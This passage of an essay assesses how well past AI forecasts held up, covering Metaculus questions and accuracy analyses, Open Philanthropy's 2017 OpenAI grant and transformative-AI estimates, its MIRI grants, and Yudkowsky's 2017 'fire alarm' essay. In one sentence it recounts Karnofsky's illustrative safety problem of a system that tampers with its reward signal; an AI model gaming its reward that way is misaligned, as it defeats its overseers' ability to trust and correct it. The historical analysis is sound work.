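The word "parity" in the title fits the exam badly, because the exam is harder than parity in some ways and much easier in others. As with the ranking in Kurzweil's bet, a machine exactly as good as its three rivals would have only an even chance of beating at least two of them, so it must be better than they are to pass reliably. The students are also specialists, and each would have to answer questions in the other two subjects. A physics graduate of one of these universities wrote on LessWrong that they were not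 at all confident of passing the test themselves. But the exam lasts only two hours and involves no physical work or long projects, so a machine could pass it and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

The author also asked forecasters to assume that somebody will hold the test. If nobody does, a moderator will have to guess how it would have gone. This would be easy if machines were either very bad or very good at it, and hard if they were in between.

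People's expectations in the first few years after 2016 are the hardest to recover. The question page displays the current community prediction, with earlier ones in the chart's history. Saved text copies of the page include the prediction at the time but not the chart. An October 2024 copy of Anthony's question gives a median of 97.5% from 1,386 forecasters. By November 2025 the median was 96%, from about 2,800 forecasters. Citing "96% on a question from 2016" would therefore present a 2025 forecast as if it were from 2016.

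If Metaculus counted forecasters the same way both times, about half of the people who had ever answered the question arrived after October 2024, so most of those in the latest figure did not take part in the argument before 2020. Metaculus has set 3 December 2016, two days after the question opened, as the time for a one-off "spot" score. Probably few people answered in those two days, but they will eventually get that score.

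The 2024 copy also gives a mean of 83.2%, much lower than the median. If the upper half of the forecasts averaged between 97.5% and 100%, the lower half must have averaged about 66% to 69%, so a large minority of forecasters were much less certain than the median forecast. This calculation is rough because Metaculus may weight the forecasts by age.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes another Metaculus question, about a more demanding kind of AGI that must also be able to assemble a car from instructions. The community's predicted date moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. Both dates accurately record what Metaculus users thought, and someone could cite either one to show that "Metaculus" had been cautious or bold.

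Many of the long-range AI questions people quote today also opened too late to record expectations from before 2020. Metaculus' question on the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, for example, opened in May 2020, eighteen years after the bet.

### How wording fails

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun whose meaning depends on common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. People understand such sentences easily, and researchers hoped that a program would need some real understanding to get them right. They organised a contest, the Winograd Schema Challenge, and Metaculus twice asked how well the entrants would do.

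Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) opened two weeks after the parity question. When it closed in February 2018, forecasters gave "significant progress" a 33% chance. It resolved as ambiguous that June, and a replacement, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony, 2018), opened three days later. The community's final forecast was a best score of 88.7. It also resolved as ambiguous, on 31 December 2020.

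Both forecasts were about particular editions of a contest, so they depended on the organisers as well as on AI. The contest seems to have taken place only once, in 2016, which would explain why there were no results to judge in 2018 or 2020. Neither the 33% nor the 88.7 will be scored. The 33% would have had a Brier score of 0.11 if the first question had resolved as no, and 0.45 if it had resolved as yes. Metaculus also leaves ambiguous questions out of its accuracy statistics, so its track record covers only questions that were clear enough to resolve.

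Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score" comparable to that* (2017) is titled as a forecast of when machines will translate as well as professionals, but it asks for the year in which a system will score 45 on BLEU, and any published result counts. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, is an automatic measure that compares a machine's output with human translations. The best English–French system of the time scored 40.56. The author took 50 as the level of a professional and split the difference.

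By the author's own numbers, a system that scores 45 has closed only 47% of the gap between 40.56 and a professional's 50. Someone who read only the title and the community's date would think that forecasters expected professional translation by then, when they had forecast something considerably easier. BLEU is also a crude guide to quality, because a translator can lose points for a good sentence by choosing different words from the reference. Somebody edited the question in August 2017 "to tweak resolution criteria", according to a note at the end. The note doesn't describe the change, so people who forecast before the edit may have answered a slightly different question.

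One of the earliest Metaculus questions has an even wider gap between title and text. It asked in November 2015 whether a robot or AI would injure a human "in the coming months". To resolve as yes, one of the 25 most-read news outlets had to report by 1 March 2016 that such a system had physically harmed someone through an error or a choice. The community prediction rose from 20% to 41% by late December, and the question resolved as no. Because the criteria required news coverage, that result reflects what the outlets reported as well as what robots did. In the 2020s debate, it is safest to quote a question's criteria along with its forecast, since the title alone often describes a claim that nobody forecast.

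### Did forecasters expect too much?

In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a series of AI questions on a separate subdomain rather than its main site. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) reports that the forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. These questions are the closest Metaculus came in these years to recording what one side of the debate expected, but Metaculus pooled the two groups' forecasts, and not all AI safety experts think a catastrophe is likely.

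In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon analysed the questions on the subdomain together with those on the main site. He found 259 AI questions, of which 64 had resolved in a form he could use. For each of these, he took the community prediction a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answer became obvious. At that point, the median question had 12 predictions on the subdomain and 39 on the main site.

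The questions that asked for a date looked like strong evidence that AI was moving faster than people had expected. Of the seven that had resolved, six did so before the community's median date, and five of those before its 25th-percentile date.

A question that asks when something will happen can resolve only once it has happened. If forecasters expect a hundred developments in 2040, on average, and are exactly right about the average, only the few that came very early will have resolved by 2021. The forecast for each of those few will have been too late, even though the forecasts as a whole were right on average.

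To deal with this, Dillon went back to all 41 date questions, including the unresolved ones, and checked the probability the community had given to each event happening by the time of his analysis. The table also gives a range for the number of events that each group of forecasts implied.

| Forecast chance of having happened | Questions | Number implied | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
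| Under 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| Over 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 to 16 | 7 |

The seven resolved questions are near the bottom of the range, so they no longer appear to be evidence of fast progress and may even be slight evidence against it. The numbers are very small, though. Dillon noted that one event in the "over 75%" group may have happened without anyone resolving the question, which would raise that group's count from two to three.

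Questions with yes-or-no answers gave a similar result. The community's median forecasts on his 41 such questions implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions were independent of one another, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. The questions were not independent, because a good or bad year for AI affects many of them at once, so 11 is less surprising than that. The lower-quartile forecasts implied 13.65, which was close to the actual number.

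On the 16 questions that asked for a number, progress was faster than the community had predicted on eight and slower on eight. The forecasts were therefore not biased towards fast or slow progress, but they were much too confident. Only two results fell inside the range to which the community had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do this badly about once in 500 times. Both of those two questions asked for the number of papers on a topic, which a forecaster can predict largely by extending a trend line.

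Some forecasts missed for reasons unrelated to how hard the AI problem was. Scores on certain tasks barely improved, apparently because nobody had tried to raise them. One system met the technical specification, but its makers had not submitted it to a journal, which the question's terms required. In another case, demand from bitcoin miners had pushed up the price of graphics chips. A forecaster who missed one of these factors had not necessarily misjudged AI.

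Many questions were overdue for resolution. The person who had written a large number of them told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but a year and a half later he had not done so. The wording and forecast history of these questions are on record, but the missing outcomes could distort the results in either direction.

Dillon found only weak evidence that the community had expected more AI progress than occurred. The yes-or-no questions he could score had all run for less than a year, with a median of 77 days. They can be used to check whether forecasters overestimated progress over those short periods, but they provide very little evidence about whether forecasters were right about the 2020s.

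### Better than a coin?

An analysis from March 2023, which Prieto also summarises, concluded more bluntly that the Metaculus community performed close to randomly on AI. At the time, Metaculus' track-record page gave the community prediction a Brier score of 0.237 on artificial intelligence, against 0.126 for all questions on the site. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Giving every AI question the same 36.5%, roughly the average outcome in that category, would have scored about 0.232, slightly better than the community.

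Metaculus published a reply that year, objecting that the 0.237 covered only some of its AI questions. It gathered all the resolved questions from four of its AI categories, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numbers or dates as answers. It scored the number and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For example, a forecast of the year an event will happen implies a probability that it will happen by 2025, by 2026, and so on. Each of these probabilities can have a Brier score, and the CRPS is the average of those scores over all possible cut-offs, so lower is again better.

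| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Number and date questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecaster who knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is better than it looks. Someone who forecasts an event at its true probability p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an event with a 40% chance. Even a perfect forecaster could expect to average 0.207 only if the events' chances were mostly below about 29% or above about 71%. Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the community's average probabilities were exactly right and redrew the outcomes many times. Even then, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

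The simulation shows that the forecasts could have been well calibrated, meaning that things the community called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be unable to tell likely developments from unlikely ones. In Dillon's set, 11 of 41 developments happened. A forecaster who gave each a 27% chance would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203. Nobody could have known the 27% in advance, so it would be unfair to call the community worse than a simple rule. Still, on this kind of question, the community's forecasts added little to the knowledge that most proposed developments don't happen on time.

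The Metaculus community's AI forecasts were better than a coin flip, as Metaculus had argued against its critics. The margin was clear on questions about numbers and dates, where the community's error was 44% smaller than that of a forecaster who knew nothing. On yes-or-no questions it was 17% smaller. The critics were right that AI was one of the community's weaker subjects. Metaculus didn't dispute this, but suspected that AI questions are harder.

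In the table, the Metaculus prediction, which sharpens the community's forecast, did better than that forecast on yes-or-no questions and worse on the others. Peter Mühlbacher, a Metaculus researcher who co-wrote the reply, explained in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions about numbers and dates where it did worst, and that sharpening made this worse. Dillon had found the same overconfidence two years earlier in a smaller sample.

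A reader of the reply noted that Metaculus was assessing its own work and asked for the data and code. Mühlbacher directed the reader to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which he called a bit of a mess. Prieto, who did not work for Metaculus, later repeated the main findings without disputing them.

As of March 2023, there was little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts on Metaculus were. In an analysis that month covering all subjects, the community's Brier score was 0.092 at the time of resolution and 0.145 a year earlier. Five years before resolution it was 0.278, worse than always forecasting 50%, but only eight questions had run long enough to be included. The argument between pessimists and optimists in the 2010s was mostly about events at least five years away.

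### The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with 111 questions, horizons from six months to more than six years, and prize money for accurate forecasters. The forecasts themselves are almost certainly later. Prieto calls the subdomain series of late 2019 and early 2020 the "previous tournament", so the questions in this one probably opened in 2020 at the earliest. They show what people expected in the early 2020s rather than before GPT-2.

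By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto, writing on Open Philanthropy's website but speaking only for himself, looked at where the true value fell within each forecast. For example, if the community gave a 90% chance that the best score on a benchmark would be below 80, and the best score was 80, then the true value was at the 90th percentile of the forecast, and progress was faster than the community had thought likely. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

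Over all 69 questions, they were spread evenly enough that he found no evidence of bias. When he separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could be chance.

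These results could mean that AI quickly gets better at well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, a possibility Prieto raised and then gave reasons to doubt. One measure of computing power was the total capacity of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. He noted that most of these run scientific simulations, and some of the best have no graphics chips. A count of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after, so they missed most of the rise in public attention. The finding on benchmarks doesn't depend on any of these measures and is more useful for judging expectations of AI's abilities.

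It also seems to conflict with Dillon's finding that forecasters had expected slightly too much, but the two analyses cover different questions. Dillon's yes-or-no questions were mostly about whether somebody would do a specific thing within a few months, and people often didn't get round to it. That problem doesn't arise with a benchmark that many laboratories are already competing on. Progress may also have sped up between the two periods. There are too few questions in each set to tell these explanations apart.

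The tournament's overall accuracy was poor. The average log score when the questions closed was 0.701, against 2.17 for all the resolved questions on the site that asked for a number or a date. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over the whole range would score 0. If the logarithms are natural, the tournament forecasts typically put about twice as much probability near the true value as an even spread would have, and the site's forecasts put nearly nine times as much. If they are base 2, the figures are about 1.6 and 4.5. The prize money evidently did not raise accuracy to the site's usual level. Accuracy was also unrelated to the number of forecasters, though every question had between 25 and 100 of them.

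About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread, which Prieto summed up as narrowly better than chance. A Metaculus employee replied that the 70% figure is misleading, and gave the example of rolling two dice. A forecaster who knows the exact odds of every total from 2 to 12 will beat one who thinks all eleven totals are equally likely only two times in three. The other third of the time, the dice show 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12, which the better forecaster rightly considered unlikely. The employee also thought the comparison with the rest of the site was unfair, because many of these questions closed more than a year before the answer came, while forecasters on most other Metaculus questions could update until much nearer the event.

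Both objections are good, but they don't explain every miss. Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the actual result fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With a well-calibrated crowd, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. He did not find that forecasts were worse over longer horizons, at least when he compared questions that resolved within a year of closing with those that took about two.

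The earlier series on the subdomain did much better. On the 11 resolved questions that asked for a number or a date, the average log score was 1.766. This may be because the forecasters were a selected group, but the questions were also different and may have been easier. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, Prieto found very weak signs that the group had been underconfident. He estimated that events they called 60% likely happened about 70% of the time, though their probabilities could also have been right given the data. He found no bias towards fast or slow progress on either kind of question. This is the only set of Metaculus forecasts from around the end of 2019 known to include AI safety experts, and it doesn't show the group expecting too much of AI, at least over the short periods that had ended by 2023.

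## What Open Philanthropy wrote when it funded OpenAI in 2017

In March 2017, two years before it commissioned the Metaculus tournament, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory founded in 2015. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the decision on its website.

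### A stake and several filters

A forecaster on Metaculus risks points, and Caplan risked $100. A funder spends its money whatever happens and could have spent it on something else, so it has a strong reason to think before it writes. Karnofsky said at a public event in June 2017 that Open Philanthropy had recommended just over $100 million in grants across all its causes the year before, so $10 million a year to OpenAI was a large commitment.

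Unlike a bet, though, a grant doesn't imply a probability, because it has no fixed payoff. In the transcript of that event published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), Karnofsky compared his approach to venture capital. A funder might make ten grants, see nine achieve nothing and be content if the tenth made up for them. He also let each programme officer spend about a tenth of their budget on grants that made no sense to him. It is therefore probably a mistake to read the $30 million as a sign of confidence.

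The published reasons are also an indirect and incomplete record of what the decision-makers thought. The person who investigated the OpenAI grant reviewed the page but didn't write it, and OpenAI staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking on the size of the grant. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

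Open Philanthropy ranked OpenAI among the leading laboratories "based in large part" on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Those two probably knew more about OpenAI than most outsiders did, but they were badly placed to judge it impartially. Open Philanthropy disclosed the ties but didn't say how far readers should discount the praise because of them.

Review by the grantee seems to have mattered less, since MIRI's staff also reviewed the pages on their grants and the first of those pages is harsh. The OpenAI page records just one past disagreement. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might prove a mistake if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement, but said it would not be surprised by future ones.

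### At least 10% by 2036

The view of AI behind the grant was already public. On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term transformative AI for systems that bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which any one of three things would meet:

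- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that leads to such a change.
- AI that could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main cause of such a change.

The term is meant to be broader than AGI, since a system could transform science without being able to do everything a person can.

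Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and called this estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident that a complete investigation would arrive at an estimate of at least 1%. In a talk the following year, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, put the chance above 10% "by 2036" (Dewey 2017). He gave a fixed date because he didn't want the organisation to go on saying "20 years" every year.

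The essay starts with surveys of experts, although Karnofsky gave them less weight than what follows. In the survey he thought most useful, researchers named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. He suspected that most answers were off the cuff and that people who answer such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about AI. Trends in computing power suggested that affordable machines might match the brain's processing power within 20 years, if they had not done so already, but he thought this was weak evidence about what AI would be able to do.

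Karnofsky's main argument came from conversations with three researchers he described as close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list was not clearly long, many of the problems might share a solution, and none obviously needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality, might be enough. Taken together, the researchers' estimates implied a probability of 10% or more.

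In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether AI would advance through many specialised insights or a few general ones. Karnofsky called the question open and thought recent progress had supplied more evidence for general methods. That view has held up well. He also thought unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow the whole field down. Language models learn mostly in this way, by predicting the next word of ordinary text, and the problem has not slowed the field as he thought it might.

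Outsiders could check the survey figures but not the conversations, and Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect to convince them. He said what would have lowered his 10% estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems or gloomier guesses from his advisers. Over the same 20 years, he gave a chance of 5% or less each to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat and to a broad, extremely effective cancer drug. These comparisons suggest that he meant 10% as a real estimate, not as a way of saying he had no idea.

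However, "at least 10%" is a minimum, so someone who thought the chance was 50% could have agreed with it. Read as exactly 10%, the forecast will have a Brier score in 2036 of 0.01 if transformative AI has not arrived and 0.81 if it has. By late 2026 no system meets the detailed definition. This barely tests the forecast, because a 10% chance spread evenly over 20 years puts only about 5% in the first ten and a half.

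It may also be hard to decide in 2036 whether the forecast came true. Muehlhauser (2019) restated it that June in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, and complained that most people who came across the definition imagined something far smaller than the industrial revolution. He added in a footnote that the effects need not have happened by 2036, as long as developments in AI had more or less "locked in" a change of that size. People could argue for years after 2036 about whether such a change had been locked in by then.

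In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that he expected the results of AI progress to be good on the whole. His "rough impression" was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, given that people would take precautions, though he thought he might change his mind within a year. He worried that his advisers and friends formed an "echo chamber", so he and his colleagues tested his views by talking to AI researchers, 25 of the 35 they asked. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent people who might have been sceptics had declined to talk, which makes the result less reassuring.

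### What Open Philanthropy expected of OpenAI

The 2017 page contains four expectations that a reader can now compare with events. None has a probability attached.

Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This can't be scored before 2037 unless transformative AI arrives first. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and is one of the leading AI companies in 2026, while no organisation devoted purely to safety has anything like its influence. This is the page's best prediction, though a probability would have improved it. "Fairly likely" could mean 60%, for a Brier score of 0.16 if the prediction comes true, or 85%, for a score of 0.02.

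Unlike a Metaculus user, a funder can also help its own forecast come true. Somebody on the funder's side, after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, later wrote that without the grant OpenAI would certainly have gone ahead, and would most likely have raised money and set up a for-profit arm sooner. Another person answered that research depends partly on luck, and that $30 million paid for more attempts before OpenAI had to impress investors. OpenAI's backers had already committed $1 billion, though they hadn't necessarily paid it. The grant probably didn't make OpenAI important, but the outcome isn't entirely independent of the forecast.

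Open Philanthropy looked for groups outside universities and government that were openly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best fits, and Vicarious, a smaller company that published less about its work, as a possible third. OpenAI is still among the leading AI developers, as is DeepMind, which is now part of a larger Google laboratory. Vicarious turned to robotics, and Alphabet bought it in 2022.

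The list left out Google Brain, whose researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, three months later. Karnofsky's 2016 essay had named Google Brain among the well-funded laboratories, so Open Philanthropy knew of it and presumably thought it did not meet the first condition, which concerned ambition. Anthropic did not exist yet. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the four people in the page's paragraph on personal ties, founded it with other former OpenAI staff in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

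The third expectation was that it is "very hard to make predictions about, and plans for, 10+ years from now". That period starts in March 2027 and has not yet begun, but the subject of the grant had already changed greatly within four years. The statement could hardly prove false, but Open Philanthropy used it to justify paying for a close relationship with a laboratory that could adapt, instead of for one line of research.

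The board seat was the main reason for the grant. Karnofsky and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what their operators intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. OpenAI did some of this work. In 2017 it published research with DeepMind on training a system from human ratings of its behaviour, a method that later helped to make ChatGPT usable. Dewey praised the collaboration that year but said that Open Philanthropy was not funding it or directly involved in it, so it is poor evidence that the board seat influenced OpenAI.

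Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to launch Anthropic. Press reporting quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison cited three people familiar with the matter, who said that the senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers and tried unsuccessfully to push out Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Directors evidently could not control OpenAI once employees and investors opposed them.

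The seat may still have had less visible influence. One person recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that it had led to good changes, which the researcher could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He described the seat as a way to help with governance at a crucial early time, which matches the grant page. He thought the grant dated from 2016, when the talks seem to have begun, but the page dates from March 2017.

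Accounts also differ slightly on who suggested the seat. The person who had reread the old messages remembered Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in. According to the page, OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing this grant. The page is the safer source, because it was written within months of the talks and both sides saw it before publication.

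In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would review its partnership with OpenAI informally each year and more deeply after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was a significant positive force. It does not seem to have published the answers. It did publish a review of an earlier AI grant, which gave $1,186,000 to a 2015 research competition run by the Future of Life Institute. In that review, Open Philanthropy (2017) asked whether it had taken part in the ways it expected and whether the competition had brought the benefits it expected. A similar review of the OpenAI grant would settle much of this argument.

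### What the page leaves out

The OpenAI page mentions no specific techniques, so the omission of language models does not show that Open Philanthropy had considered them and thought them unpromising. The other texts of 2016 and 2017 are better evidence. Karnofsky's essay lists advances in image recognition, speech, Go and Atari games, and mentions translation in passing. To explain a safety problem, he described a system that learns to maximise a reward and finds a way to tamper with the reward signal. Dewey's talk gave priority to learning rewards from people and to reliability in unfamiliar situations. Their typical future AI was an agent pursuing a goal, and none of these texts singles out training a program on vast amounts of text as the likely route to advanced AI.

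The page's description of OpenAI begins "OpenAI is a non-profit", and the page also does not mention a change in its corporate form. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. After a reorganisation in 2025, the non-profit held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Vox Media quoted a critic who thought the non-profit would never make a decision that was bad for the company.

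The weight to give this omission depends on how likely Open Philanthropy was to mention such a plan if it knew of one. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that it privately expected the change. If there was a one in five chance that it would have disclosed that expectation, the omission lowers the probability to 44%, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.44. If the chance was four in five, the probability falls to 17%. Open Philanthropy was taking on oversight of governance, so it had good reason to care about the change, which favours the 17% figure. But OpenAI reviewed the text and might have objected to any mention of unfinished plans, which favours the 44% figure. The omission is some evidence that Open Philanthropy did not expect the change, but it is poor evidence that nobody at OpenAI was thinking about it.

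### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy also funded the best-known pessimists and explained its doubts about them at length. It first gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016). MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as its largest to date.

For the first grant, Open Philanthropy had reviewed five papers and results in MIRI's "Agent Foundations" programme, highly theoretical work on how an ideal reasoner should behave. Most of them concerned how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, and eight outside academics reviewed the work. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One summary compared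 all five results to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the poor reviews are very weak evidence about the quality of the work. MIRI wrote down its prediction before the reviews, so it wasn't an excuse made up afterwards.

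The advisers agreed strongly that the programme was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. This judgement concerned one scenario, and deep learning has so far been the route AI has taken. The same scenario explains the OpenAI grant, because Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to matter most in it. In 2017 Dewey said that a major test of any project was whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. As with Yudkowsky's "between 8 and 40 years", planning around the scenario did not mean expecting it, and Open Philanthropy's published figure for its probability was only "at least 10%".

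Open Philanthropy also described MIRI as assigning an "unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and as pessimistic about how hard general safety measures would be. This description is useful because it comes from an informed observer who did not share MIRI's view. It shows that MIRI's estimate stood out even among people who worried about AI, but it gives no number, so the gap could have been between 5% and 20% or between 20% and 90%.

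| Award | Amount | Main published reasons |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Uncertainty about its own low opinion of the research; MIRI's early work on the problem; few others in the field |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | One very positive review by a leading machine learning researcher |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |

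In 2016 Open Philanthropy saw a case for giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude". It also saw a "strong chance" that it would renew the grant in 2017, and it did. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it made the second grant larger because the case for a nontrivial chance of extremely valuable results had become much more robust, although its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. The write-up of the third grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), gave almost no new reasons.

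Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI thus grew several times over, while its published opinion of MIRI's research hardly changed. Its reasons for the larger grants do not suggest that it was coming to share MIRI's pessimism. The $10 million OpenAI received in a single year was still more than all three MIRI grants together.

### How accurate were the funder's forecasts?

When Open Philanthropy staff recommend a grant, they can include predictions with probabilities and dates in an internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will open offices in two more countries by a certain day. They do this partly because people easily forget what they expected a grantee to accomplish. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 such predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false.

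The average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. The score starts with a term that depends only on how often events happen, which was almost exactly 0.25 here because 51% of the predictions came true. It then subtracts resolution, which measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't, and adds a penalty for poor calibration. Prieto put resolution at 0.037, out of a possible 0.25, so the calibration penalty must have been about 0.004 (0.25 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217). The staff were fairly well calibrated, but not good at telling which grants would meet their targets. Prieto noted that most of the predictions took seconds or minutes to produce.

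He also found that only slightly more than half of the eight events to which staff gave more than a 90% chance happened. Long-range forecasts were no less accurate than short-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Only 13% of all the predictions had horizons of four or more years.

Staff usually scored their own predictions, and 487 were overdue. The predictions cover every cause that Open Philanthropy funds, from hens' cages to vaccines, and many are about hiring or renewals, so their average is weak evidence of whether Karnofsky was right about OpenAI or about 2036.

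The more interesting forecasts are probably in the same database. Karnofsky said in June 2017, three months after the OpenAI grant, that the internal write-ups were meant to include predictions with probabilities. Prieto found between three and eight predictions in a typical write-up, and more for larger grants. If the OpenAI write-up followed this form, Open Philanthropy has a dated list of what it thought OpenAI would do and how likely each item was, which would be better evidence than anything on the public page.

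## Forum reactions to GPT-2 in 2019

Bloggers and forum users began to argue seriously about language models in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Open Philanthropy's public texts of 2016 and 2017 never present these models, which became the main form of AI in the 2020s, as the likely route to advanced AI. In October 2017, Yudkowsky complained that experts who called AGI distant could not say what AI would fail to do in the near future.

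### What a panel thought impossible

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with an experiment in which smoke seeps into a room. Students alone in the room respond 75% of the time, but students in a group respond much less often because they are afraid of looking foolish. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets everybody leave without embarrassment, and that nothing similar would announce AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), sent on 16 October, quotes his warning that people who wait for a signal will, in the average case, do nothing until it is essentially over.

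To show that the experts' confidence was unreliable, Yudkowsky told a story about a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. They named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Metaculus also asked about. Yudkowsky added that a breakthrough on the puzzles came within months, though it fell short of 80% and the forecast still had about a year to run.

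Yudkowsky's account is a later recollection by an interested party. He asked the question to expose the panel's overconfidence, chose what to report about the answers, and did not name the people who gave them. The panelists may also have been silent because the question was hard. The least impressive impossible feat is by definition close to the edge of what is possible, where even a very good forecaster would be least sure. The essay is good evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2017 but weaker evidence of how the panel behaved.

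The Winograd answer can be scored, and it was right. In February 2019, after the two years were up, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 scored 70.7%, compared with a previous best of 63.7%. But other researchers reported 90% that July, so extending the deadline by less than a year would have made the panellist wrong.

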